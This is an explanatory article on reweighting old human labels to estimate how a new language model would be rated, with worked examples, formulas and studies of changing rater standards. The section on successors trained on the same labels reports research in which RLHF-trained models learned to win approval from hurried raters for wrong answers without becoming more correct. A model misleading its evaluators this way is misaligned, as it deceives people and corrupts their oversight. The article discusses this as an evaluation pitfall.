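# Reweighting old human labels to estimate how a new language model would be rated

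## What reweighting old labels does

Importance reweighting is a statistical method for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. Evaluators of language models use it to estimate how people would rate a new model's answers from the ratings people gave an older model's answers. They weight each old rating by the new model's probability of writing that answer divided by the old model's, so a rating counts double if the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write the answer.

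Reweighting is attractive because human ratings of language models are expensive and slow to collect. According to *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), evaluators therefore usually have few labels, and those few tend to be for models older than the one they are evaluating. Leading models also change quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026), in *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model*, tracked which model ranked highest on its Capabilities Index, a single score computed from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held it in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each.

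Seven weeks is only a rough guide to how quickly ratings become outdated. Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even if the rise is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and a model that loses first place may stay in service for a long time. Still, a two-month rating campaign can easily end after interest has moved to a newer model. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem. Developers collect new human judgements after each round of training on human feedback, and some of that work might be unnecessary if judgements of one model's responses could be used to evaluate another.

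### The two sets and the number wanted

The evaluator has two sets of text. The labelled set contains n prompts, each with the old model's response and a human rater's label. The unlabelled set contains N prompts, each with an unrated response from the successor, the newer model whose human score the evaluator wants to estimate. Because the successor's responses are easy to generate, N is often much larger than n.

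An output z is a prompt together with its response. The old model's outputs follow a distribution p, and the successor's follow a distribution q. Let g(z) be the label that people would give z, or the average label if raters disagree. The goal is to estimate the mean of g under q, which is the average human label over the successor's outputs. If labels are 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, this mean is the share of the successor's outputs that people would accept.

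The distribution q depends on the prompts as well as the model. In Xiang and colleagues' set-up, both sets of prompts come from the same distribution, so p and q differ only in how the two models respond. An evaluator whose old prompts came from a different group of users or a different year also has to correct for the difference in prompts. A score for the new model means little unless the evaluator specifies which prompts it covers.

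The ordinary average of the n old labels estimates the mean of g under p, which is the old model's score. More labels of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't estimate the new model's score.

### The reweighting identity

Two lines of algebra connect the two means. The sums run over all possible outputs z:

mean of g under q = Σ q(z) · g(z)

= Σ p(z) · (q(z) / p(z)) · g(z) = mean of w · g under p, where w(z) = q(z) / p(z)

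The second line multiplies and divides each term by p(z). The ratio w is called the density ratio, or weight. It is above 1 for outputs the successor is more likely to produce than the old model, and below 1 for outputs it is less likely to produce. The right-hand side is an average over the old model's outputs, which have labels, so an evaluator can estimate it by multiplying each old label by its weight and averaging the n products. The result is called the plain weighted estimate. If the weights are correct, it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated samples.

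The same algebra shows that reweighting changes the estimate by the covariance, under p, between the weight and the label. When the identity holds in full, this equals the successor's mean minus the old model's mean. A successor can therefore write very differently from the old model and still earn the same score, if people liked the old outputs it is more likely to produce just as much, on average, as the ones it is less likely to produce.

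The identity divides by p(z), so p(z) must be above zero for everything the successor writes, which means the old model must have been able to write it too. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this as a condition on supports, where a distribution's support is the set of things that can occur under it. The support of the target distribution (here the successor's) must lie inside that of the source (the old model's). Adil and Błasiok (2025) point out in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* that if the two supports have nothing in common, estimation is impossible even when both distributions are known exactly, because no label carries information about what the successor writes.

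Partial overlap is the more likely case. Outputs that the old model never writes drop out of the second line, so the weighted mean includes only the part of q that p covers. Setting g(z) to 1 everywhere shows that the mean weight under p equals the share of the new model's outputs that the old model could have written, which is 1 under full overlap.

Overlap can also be weak. Suppose the old model wrote some kind of output once in ten thousand times and the successor writes it every tenth time. The identity is still exact, but each such output in the labelled set carries a weight of 1,000, and most labelled sets would contain none. Bhargava and colleagues prove that their version of the weighted estimate is unbiased, and note that its variance can be high when the two models are far apart. Statisticians express the lost precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted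 labels that would give about the same variance.

The identity also requires people to label both sets of outputs in the same way. The function g describes how people would label the successor's outputs in the first line, and how they did label the old model's outputs in the second. Reweighting treats these as one function, so raters shown the same prompt and response must give the same label on average, whichever model wrote the response and whenever they read it. New instructions for raters, a stricter group of raters, or a public that has come to expect more would break this condition. Adil and Błasiok call this assumption by its usual name, covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes between the two samples but the distribution of the label given the input does not.

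The evaluator can often detect poor overlap by comparing the texts in the two sets. It is harder to check whether people would still label text the same way, because the unlabelled set has no labels to compare with the old ones. For that, the evaluator needs records of how the old ratings were made, or a few new ratings.

### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians have used weights of this kind for decades. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces the technique to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, and illustrates it with an opinion survey in which some of the people contacted don't reply. A statistician can use census figures and the age, sex and income of those who do reply to estimate how likely each sort of person was to reply, and then weight each reply by the inverse of that probability. If people under 30 reply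 half as often as everyone else, each of their replies counts double. The old model is like the survey's response process because it produced outputs in different proportions than the new model would, and the weights correct for the difference.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied the idea from surveys to fitting predictive models. He studied the case where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the population of interest. He showed that if the form of the model is wrong, the best weights in large samples are w, the ratio of the inputs' density in the population to their density in the observations. If the form is right, it is best not to weight, because a correct equation holds for all inputs and it matters little where the data came from. The plain weighted estimate of a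 mean contains no equation for how labels depend on outputs, so it still needs the weights. The result may help explain why a good predictor of the labels can make an estimate less dependent on the weights.

Shimodaira was concerned with fitting a model. Adil and Błasiok study the simpler problem an evaluator faces, which is to estimate the mean of an unknown bounded function under one distribution to within a chosen error. The evaluator has a sample from that distribution without the function's values, and a sample from another distribution with them. Adil and Błasiok note that if both distributions were known, the identity would give an unbiased estimate, and its variance would be controlled if the ratio stayed bounded for typical inputs. Most research has therefore focused on learning the ratio.

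The same calculation arose in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards of its actions. Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one policy, a rule for choosing an action in a given situation, from the records of another. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, stressed how their algorithms relate to importance sampling, the classical name for averaging with the weights w. Dudík and colleagues discuss an application to internet advertising, where a website can observe a visitor's response only to the advertisement it displayed. To evaluate a new rule for choosing advertisements, the analyst keeps the visits in which both rules would make the same choice and divides each result by the probability of that choice under the old rule. If the old rule had a one-in-ten chance of displaying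 the advertisement, the result counts ten times. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists off-policy reinforcement learning among the problems in which covariate shift arises, so the two literatures largely use different terms for the same calculation.

A language model fits this scheme if the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. Bhargava and colleagues used lists of responses that one model had generated and people had ranked to estimate how often another model's first response would be people's favourite. Xiang and colleagues treat the case described above, in which each response has its own label. The algebra is the same as for advertisements, but text is harder for two reasons. A model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts rather than a limited stock of advertisements. And while a website can record the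 probability of each advertisement it chooses, outsiders who use a model through a company's interface often cannot obtain the probability of any text. A researcher can test the estimates on a model that people have already rated, by hiding its ratings and then comparing the estimate with them.

### A worked example

Suppose people have labelled 2,000 of the old model's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They accepted 65% of the 1,400 short answers and 80% of the 600 long ones. The old model's score is (910 + 480) / 2,000, or 0.695.

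In the unlabelled set, 20% of the successor's answers are short, 70% are long, and 10% cite documents that the system retrieved before answering, which the old model's answers never did. The weight for each kind of answer is the successor's share of that kind divided by the old model's share.

| Kind of answer | Old labels | Accepted | Old model's share | Successor's share | Weight | Contribution to the weighted mean |
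|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,400 | 65% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.13 |
| Long | 600 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.333 | 0.56 |
| Citing retrieved documents | 0 | unknown | 0 | 0.10 | undefined | none |

These weights depend only on the kind of answer, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow but requires a stronger assumption about the labels. The estimate assumes that people would accept the successor's long answers 80% of the time, as they did the old model's. If the successor writes better long answers, reweighting the old labels cannot show the improvement.

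The plain weighted estimate is 0.13 + 0.56 = 0.69. This is too low as a score for the successor unless people would reject every answer that cites documents, because those answers add nothing to the sum. The estimate does correctly measure the contribution of the covered part. The mean weight is (1,400 × 0.286 + 600 × 2.333) / 2,000 = 0.9, which shows that a tenth of the successor's output is missing from the estimate.

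Many evaluators would divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives the self-normalised estimate, here 0.69 / 0.9 = 0.767. This estimate always stays within the range of the labels, while the plain estimate can fall outside it. Suppose a sample had only 20 old answers, 9 of which happened to be long, and people had accepted all 20. With the same two weights, the plain estimate would be 1.21, an impossible share, while the self-normalised one would be 1. The self-normalised estimate also remains correct when the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels. It has a small bias, which shrinks as n grows.

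Even after dividing by the sum of the weights, a few very large weights can still make the estimate unstable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) compares ways to fit a model under covariate shift, and describes the full ratio as unbiased and free of tuning parameters but numerically unstable. It also describes Shimodaira's compromise, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, adding some bias but improving robustness. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 0.535 and 1.528, and the self-normalised estimate falls to 0.733, roughly midway between the old model's score and the fully weighted one.

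None of these adjustments supplies the missing labels. An evaluator who reports 0.767 assumes that people would accept the document-citing answers at the same rate as the rest of the successor's output, and nothing in the 2,000 labels supports that. The old model scored 0.695, so the successor looks slightly worse on the plain estimate of 0.69 and clearly better on the self-normalised estimate of 0.767, though both use the same labels and weights. Without ratings of the document-citing answers, an evaluator can at most put bounds on what that tenth of the output contributes to the score. The self-normalised estimate alone doesn't show that labels are missing, so the mean weight of 0.9 should be reported with it.

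## Deciding which old labels can be reused

Weights correct for differences in what the two models write, but not for changes in how people judge it. Suppose raters have become stricter since they labelled the answers in the worked example, and would now accept 70% of the long ones instead of 80%. The self-normalised estimate would still be 0.767, but by today's standard the covered part of the successor's output would score (0.13 + 0.49) / 0.9 = 0.689.

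Let g_old(z) be the average label people gave output z when the old ratings were made, and g_now(z) the average label they would give it today. With correct weights and full overlap, reweighting estimates the mean of g_old under q. If the evaluator wants the mean of g_now, the error is the mean of g_old − g_now under q, which they can't determine from the texts alone.

Whether a change in standards matters depends on how the evaluator will use the score. To compare the successor with the old model's 0.695, the evaluator needs both scores on the original standard, which the old labels reflect. Predicting the result of a new rating campaign requires a score based on today's standard.

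### What can change a label

The largest study of rising standards, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They pick the better answer, call a tie, or mark both as bad. The study analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote, so keeping the same raters would not have prevented the change.

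At that rate, six months would add about ten points. This is only a rough guide for other labels, because the votes concern pairs of answers and come from volunteers. The records also lack the prompts' text, so harder questions could explain part of the rise. But it was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, difficulty and length. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Old votes for the better of two answers are therefore safer to reuse than old verdicts of "acceptable".

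A different group of raters can shift scores just as much. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analyzes reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI system. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The system's estimated reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations over five months, but the raw scores leveled off when the stricter reviewer joined. Zhang and Esposito could separate differences between reviewers from changes in the system only because the reviewers' batches overlapped. The study covered only three reviewers at one firm, so it can't establish how large such gaps usually are, but this gap was larger than the improvement the firm wanted to measure.

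Even the same raters may score differently under a new rubric. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), two graders gave some of the lowest average scores on one question at first, and the highest after extensive training on a rubric. This was a small exercise with students' answers, but it shows why the evaluator needs to know which instructions applied to each label. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends recording the guideline version with every score. Raters' working conditions might also affect their scores, though *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents this as a hypothesis to test.

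Some labels go out of date because the world has changed. An answer that correctly named a country's president in 2024 may be wrong today, even though the text and the rubric are the same. The evaluator can look for prompts whose answers depend on the date, and relabel or drop them. If they are dropped, the score covers only the remaining prompts.

Raters may also have seen more than the prompt and response. If the interface showed a trace of the model's tool use, such as its searches, the label applies to the prompt, trace and response together, and the weight must cover all three. A visible model name is harder to handle, because the model's reputation may have affected the labels. Adding the name to the output z would leave no overlap, because no old output has the successor's name. Chatbot Arena avoids this problem by revealing names only after the vote. If raters saw the names before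 labeling, the evaluator has to assume that the names made little difference, or test this by having people relabel some answers without them.

### Votes between two responses

A vote between two responses depends on both of them, so the prompt x, the response y and the opponent's response y′ should be reweighted together. Xiang and colleagues do this by computing an embedding of each response, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and joining the candidate's embedding to the opponent's before calculating weights.

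If the two models answer independently, the weight has two factors:

weight = [q(y | x) / p(y | x)] × [r_new(y′ | x) / r_old(y′ | x)]

Here q(y | x) is the probability that the successor answers prompt x with y, and r_old and r_new are the probabilities of the opponents' responses in the old votes and in the comparison the evaluator wants. If the opponents stay the same, the second factor is 1, and the result is the successor's win rate against the old opponents. Those opponents may be easy to beat by now. The evaluator can give more weight to votes against stronger opponents, but only if the old votes include some. Suppose half the old votes were against a weak opponent and half against a strong one, and the evaluator wants 90% of the comparisons to be against the strong one. Each vote against the strong opponent then gets a weight of 1.8, and each vote against the weak one gets 0.2, before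 any correction for the successor's own responses.

Bhargava and colleagues study rankings in which one model writes all the responses, so replacing the model changes the whole list. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each of two independently drawn responses, the pair's weight is four, and longer lists can produce far more extreme weights. They reduce the variance by computing the weight for the unordered set of responses, which is valid if the order in which people see the responses doesn't affect their preferences.

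### When the prompts have changed too

If the old and new prompts come from different distributions, the weight splits into a prompt ratio and a response ratio:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(x) / p(x)] × [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

Suppose programming questions made up 20% of the old prompts and make up 40% of today's. Their prompt ratio is 2, and the ratio for all other prompts is 0.75. If the old model gave long answers to 45% of programming questions and the new model gives them to 90%, the response ratio for long answers to these questions is also 2. Each old label for such an answer is then counted four times, because the two ratios are multiplied.

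The prompt ratio doesn't depend on either model, so the evaluator can estimate it from the prompts alone, which are often plentiful, and reuse it for the next successor. Keeping the two ratios separate also lets the evaluator tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or from what people ask it.

A simpler option is to run the new model on the old prompts. The prompt ratio is then 1 and only the responses need reweighting, but the resulting score applies only to the old prompts. Neither approach helps with subjects that the old prompts don't cover.

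### Successors trained on the same labels

Developers may have trained the new model on the labels the evaluator wants to reuse, either directly or through a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements. In that case, the old labels can overstate the new model's score.

One cause is chance. Suppose the old model wrote two equally good answers, and a lenient rater happened to accept one while a strict rater rejected the other. Training on these labels makes the new model more likely to write the accepted answer and less likely to write the rejected one. Reweighting then counts the acceptance more than the rejection, so the estimate rises although the answers are no better.

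The plain weighted estimate is unbiased if the new policy is independent of the labelled data. *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Hao and colleagues, 2022) shows that if training picks the policy with the highest estimate on those data, the estimate is too high on average, unless every sample of data would lead to the same choice. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, even a single training step towards a higher estimate creates an upward bias if the step is small enough.

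More data can reduce the bias but may not eliminate it. *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems* (2020) compared samples of 100 and 1,000 and found less bias in the larger one. Ying and colleagues conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate the bias, because their upper bound on the error doesn't fall to zero as the sample grows. The bound may be loose, so this doesn't prove that the error persists. Still, relying on sample size would be unwise, because a large language model can fit individual labels closely.

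Labels that played no part in training are safer for evaluation. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests a version of this approach in which the analyst learns a new policy on part of the data, evaluates it on the rest, and repeats this for each part. The result describes the learning procedure rather than one finished policy, and retraining a language model several times would usually cost more than collecting new ratings. A developer can instead set aside a random share of the prompts, with all their labels, before training and reweight only those labels.

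Held-out labels don't solve the problem if raters make systematic mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models on automatic substitutes for human ratings. People who had a few minutes per item then judged whether the outputs were correct. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

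Hurried raters sometimes approve incorrect answers. These approvals belong in the estimate if the evaluator wants to know how often such raters will approve of the new model, but they inflate a score meant to measure correctness. Held-out labels from the same raters won't reveal the inflation because they contain the same mistakes. Correcting it requires better labels, for instance from experts with more time.

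Reward models also make mistakes that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how reward models and language-model judges respond to features such as length and structure, and found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Old human labels can help here. If training on a reward model has made the new model wordier and people never liked wordy answers, their labels for the old model's wordy answers will lower the estimate, provided the old model wrote enough of them.

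### Relabelling a sample

The evaluator can test for changed standards by having today's raters relabel 200 old items under today's rubric, without seeing the old labels or the model's name. The change for each item is the new label minus the old one, so it is −1, 0 or 1. If the labels differ on a share f of m items and the mean change is d, the standard error of the mean change is √((f − d²) / m). If 15% of the 200 labels differ and the mean change is near zero, the standard error is √(0.15 / 200), or about 0.027.

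Two raters often disagree about the same answer, so some labels will flip even if the standard hasn't changed. The test measures whether more labels flip in one direction than the other. If 15 items go from acceptable to unacceptable and 15 go the other way, the mean change is zero. If 21 become unacceptable and only 9 become acceptable, the mean change is −0.06, which is more than two standard errors from zero and good evidence that raters have become stricter.

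A test at the usual 5% level on a sample of 200 items can miss changes that matter. It would usually miss a true change of 0.03, and would miss a change of 0.077 about one time in five. The evaluator should therefore report the mean change with its interval, roughly ±0.054 here, and not treat a non-significant result as proof that nothing has changed. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

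The choice of which answers to relabel also matters. A random sample of the old answers would be 70% short, but short answers make up only two-ninths of the covered part of the successor's output. If raters have become stricter mainly about long answers, a random sample will understate the effect. Sampling in proportion to the weights would give about 44 short and 156 long answers. The mean change in their labels can then be added directly to the self-normalised estimate, so a change of −0.06 would lower it from 0.767 to about 0.707. The uncertainty in the correction adds to that of the estimate.

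Evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests that such corrections can work. For each model, Chen and colleagues measured the monthly change in "both are bad" votes on other models' pairs and subtracted it from the model's own results. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although four of the eighteen models still had a significant trend. The researchers note that fixed models still receive new prompts, so fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter reference. Relabelling old items keeps both fixed. If the change differs between kinds of answer, each kind needs its own correction, and 200 items may be too few to estimate them all.

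### Pooling labels from several old models

An evaluator may have usable labels from more than one predecessor. The obvious approach is to weight each label by the successor's probability divided by that of the model that wrote the answer, and then average all the results. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, show that a different denominator works better. It is the mixture of the old models' distributions, each in proportion to its number of labels:

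p_mix(z) = Σ (n_i / n) · p_i(z), and w(z) = q(z) / p_mix(z)

Here n_i is the number of labels from old model i and n is the total. An answer that one predecessor rarely wrote no longer receives a huge weight if another wrote it often. Every answer the successor could write must be one that at least one predecessor could also write. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if every predecessor could write all of these answers, the mixture estimate's variance is never higher than that of the obvious approach.

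Suppose the evaluator in the worked example finds 500 labels from a second old model, whose answers were 20% short, 40% long and 40% citing retrieved documents.

| Kind of answer | First model's labels | Second model's labels | Share of pool | Successor's share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,400 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| Long | 600 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 2.19 |
| Citing retrieved documents | 0 | 200 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.25 |

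The pool now covers every kind of answer, and the mean weight rises from 0.9 to 1. The effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is about 1,450, compared with 2,500 actual labels. With separate denominators, each of the 200 document-citing answers would have a weight of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and together they would represent only 2% of the successor's output instead of 10%.

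Adding labels can still make an estimate worse. In a small example by Agarwal and colleagues, one old policy resembles the new one and another is very different. An estimate that uses one observation from each has a variance of 64.27 with separate denominators and 12.43 with the mixture. Dropping the observation from the very different policy reduces the variance to 4.27. They also propose giving each source a weight that depends on its variance, which lowers the estimate's variance slightly further, to 4.19. That method requires every source to cover the successor's output, so it would not work for the first old model here, which never cited documents. Methods that also use a predictor of the labels can combine several sources too.

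Every set of labels in the pool has to meet the same labelling standard. In the example, all the labels for document-citing answers come from the second campaign, so if its raters were unusually lenient, those answers will look better than they are. The evaluator can partly check for this by having the first campaign's raters relabel some of the 300 short and long answers from the second campaign. They should also relabel some document-citing answers, since the second campaign's raters may have been lenient about those and strict about the rest.

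## Choosing what the weights are computed on: the full text or a summary of it

The weights in the worked example came from a table with three kinds of answer. With real texts, an evaluator has to choose whether the weights depend on the exact wording, on a list of features such as length and topic, or on a single feature. More detail usually reduces bias but makes the weights more variable, and too little detail can make a worthless estimate look reliable.

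### The exact ratio

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To find the weight of an old response, the evaluator feeds the prompt and the response to both models without letting either write anything new, a procedure called teacher forcing. The calculation has four steps:

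1. Read off the log-probability that each model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
2. Add up the log-probabilities for each model.
3. Subtract the old model's total from the successor's.
4. Exponentiate the difference, which gives w = q(y | x) / p(y | x).

Suppose a 200-token response has a total log-probability of −180 under the successor and −182 under the old model. The difference is 2, so the weight is e², or about 7.4, even though the successor assigns the average token a probability only 1% higher. Because these small differences add up, weights become more extreme as responses get longer.

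Both totals must describe the models as people used them, including their sampling settings. Temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random, changes every token's probability. Some other settings exclude unlikely tokens, so an old model that used them may have been unable to write some of the successor's responses. A model that always picks the most likely token has only one possible response to each prompt, which leaves almost no overlap between the two models' responses.

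The models should also divide text into tokens in the same way. If they don't, the two totals are the probabilities of different token sequences that spell the same text, so the ratio is not exact, though the error may be small. Models that reason privately before answering are harder to handle, because the probability of the visible answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. The ratios can be unreliable even with full access. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found them unreliable even for a copy of the same model.

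Dividing each total by the number of tokens N makes the weights vary much less, but it changes what they estimate. It is the same as taking the Nth root of w, so the weight of 7.4 becomes 1.01. Shimodaira's compromise also raises weights to a power below 1, but here the power is 1/N, which is close to zero for a response of ordinary length. The reweighted labels then represent a distribution proportional to p^(1 − 1/N) · q^(1/N). This is almost the old model's own distribution, so the estimate stays close to the old model's score, which is why it is stable.

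Length normalisation does suit another way of reusing labels, which *Near-Negative Distinction* (Laban, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents for models that write questions, answers and summaries. The method needs the successor's likelihoods but not the old model's. For each prompt, the evaluator pairs a response people rated well with one they rated badly. The successor passes if it gives the better response the higher log-probability per token. Ten teachers had labelled 3,164 quiz questions from seven models, and ranking those models by pass rate matched the teachers' ranking more closely than any of eight automatic metrics did (a rank correlation of 0.78, against 0.65 at most). On summaries, two of the metrics ranked the models better.

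However, a pass rate is not an estimate of the human score. Judging which of two old responses is better is a different task from writing a good one. Teachers accepted more questions from the model BART-Large than from ProphetNet (58.4% against 53.5%), but ProphetNet passed more tests (67.7% against 64.2%).

### The ratio on a representation

The alternative is to compute weights on a representation, a summary s of the prompt and response. Let p(s) and q(s) be the probabilities that an output of the old model or the successor has representation s. If the old model could have written everything the successor writes, then, summing over all outputs z with representation s:

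w(s) = q(s) / p(s) = Σ q(z) / p(s) = Σ [p(z) / p(s)] · w(z)

The term in square brackets is the probability of z among the old model's outputs with that representation. The weight on the representation is therefore the conditional mean of the full weight over those outputs.

The weight w(s) never varies more than the full weight w(z), because it averages w(z) over outputs with the same representation. The variance of w(z) equals the variance of w(s) plus the average variance of w(z) among outputs with the same representation, and that last term cannot be negative. Using w(s) usually lowers the variance of the estimate too, but not always. If people reject the outputs with the largest full weights, the products of weight and label can vary less with w(z) than with w(s).

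The bias follows from a similar split. Among outputs with the same representation, the mean of w(z) · g(z) is the product of the two means plus their covariance. The coarser weight keeps the product and loses the covariance:

bias = − average over s of Cov(w(z), g(z) given s)

A representation therefore captures the covariance of weight and label across its categories and misses the covariance within them.

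In the worked example, suppose half of the old model's 600 long answers begin with a direct answer and half begin with background. People accepted 95% of the direct ones and 65% of the others, which is 80% overall, as before. Long, direct answers make up 60% of the successor's output, and other long answers make up 10%. Their full weights are 0.60 / 0.15 = 4 and 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.667, which average to 2.333, the weight used earlier for all long answers. The true contribution of long answers is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.635, but giving them all a weight of 2.333 yields 0.56. The difference of 0.075 is the covariance between full weight and acceptance within long answers, 0.25, multiplied by their 30% share of the old model's output.

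So reweighting can account for the successor's better long answers, provided the old model sometimes wrote such answers and the representation distinguishes them from worse ones. Doing this reduces the effective sample size from 958 to 642.

### When a summary is enough

Online shops and streaming services face the same problem when they choose among thousands of products or films. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) compute the weights on a description of each item, such as its category, instead of on the item itself. They prove that the estimate is unbiased if the old policy can produce every description that the new one produces, and if the item affects the reward only through its description, given the context. If, in addition, the old policy can choose every item that the new one chooses, the estimate's variance is never higher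 than with weights computed on the items.

For text, the no-direct-effect condition means that if two responses to the same prompt have the same representation, they must receive the same label on average. This is stricter than necessary, because the bias formula allows the average labels to differ as long as the differences are unrelated to the full weights.

Computing weights on shared descriptions can also restore overlap between the old and new policies. In a small example by Saito and Joachims, the new policy chooses one item 20% of the time and the old policy never chooses it, so the item's weight is undefined. The items share three possible descriptions, whose weights are 1.5, 0.55 and 1.2. The estimate can use the rewards of other items with the same descriptions in place of that item's missing rewards.

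Suppose all of the successor's document-citing answers are long, and the evaluator computes the weights from length alone. Long answers then make up 80% of the successor's output, their weight is 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.667, and the estimate is 0.13 + 0.64 = 0.77. The mean weight rises from 0.9 to 1, so it no longer shows that a tenth of the successor's output has no matching labels. The estimate now assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people accept long answers with citations exactly as often as they accepted the old model's long answers without them.

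Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call the no-direct-effect condition unrealistic and add a reward predictor so that they can rely on a weaker one. Saito and Joachims themselves recommend deliberately violating the condition when there are few labels. In one of their simulations, each item had a description with 20 parts, all of which affected the reward. The error was lowest when the weights ignored four of the parts, because this reduced variance by more than it added bias. Weights based on the description also had a larger advantage over full weights in small samples. With 1,000 possible items, the mean squared error of full weights was about nine times as large with 800 records and about five times as large with 25,600.

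Another way to shorten a text is to keep only what bears on the outcome. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study questions such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The analyst has to compare emails that are alike in other respects, such as topic, but cannot adjust for the whole text. The text determines whether the email is polite, so no polite email has a rude counterpart with the same words. Gui and Veitch call this violation of overlap "apparent" because much of what reveals the tone may be unrelated to the other causes of a quick reply.

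They first train a language model to make two predictions of the outcome from the text, one as if the email were polite and one as if it were rude, and keep only those predictions. They then estimate the probability that an email with a given pair of predictions is polite, and use it for weighting. The method assumes that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and that overlap holds for the parts of the text that matter to both tone and outcome.

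In model evaluation, the model that wrote the text takes the place of politeness, and the human label takes the place of the reply. Reweighting already assumes that people judge a text the same way whoever wrote it, so one prediction is enough. If the representation were g(z) itself, all outputs with the same representation would have the same average label and the bias would be zero, but an evaluator who knew g(z) wouldn't need weights. With a fitted predictor, some bias remains if its errors are related to the full weights, for example if it overrates a style that the successor uses more often.

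### How easily a classifier can tell two models apart

Including every available feature can create a problem that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes for comparisons of treated and untreated people. Adding more characteristics makes it more plausible that the analyst has accounted for every relevant difference, but less plausible that the two groups overlap, because the characteristics predict more accurately who received the treatment.

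*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that the more characteristics are measured, the more similar two groups must be on average to overlap well. Suppose the groups are the same size and the probability of treatment stays between 10% and 90% whatever a person's characteristics, which keeps every weight between 1/9 and 9. If the characteristics are uncorrelated, the difference between the groups' means, averaged across characteristics, can be at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 characteristics and 0.084 with 1,000. Text embeddings often have about a thousand dimensions. Strong correlations between dimensions loosen the limit, but two models that differ slightly in very many ways can still have poor overlap.

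D'Amour and colleagues also show that overlap limits how accurately a classifier can tell two groups apart. If the probability of belonging to either group never falls below η, no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. Estimating the mean for one group, as an evaluator does for the successor, only requires an upper limit on the weights. If no weight exceeds W and the classifier is given equal numbers of outputs from each model, then by a similar argument it must be wrong at least 1 / (2W) of the time. A very accurate classifier therefore proves that some weights on the full text are large.

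Classifiers of this kind are very accurate. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to several models from 2024 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's responses and tested it on the other 1,000. Given a response from one of five chat models, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

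| Texts to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two chat models from different developers | 97.2–99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training | 96.8% |
| Two sizes of Qwen2.5 | 63.1–85.5% |
| One model with two sampling methods | at most 59.6% |

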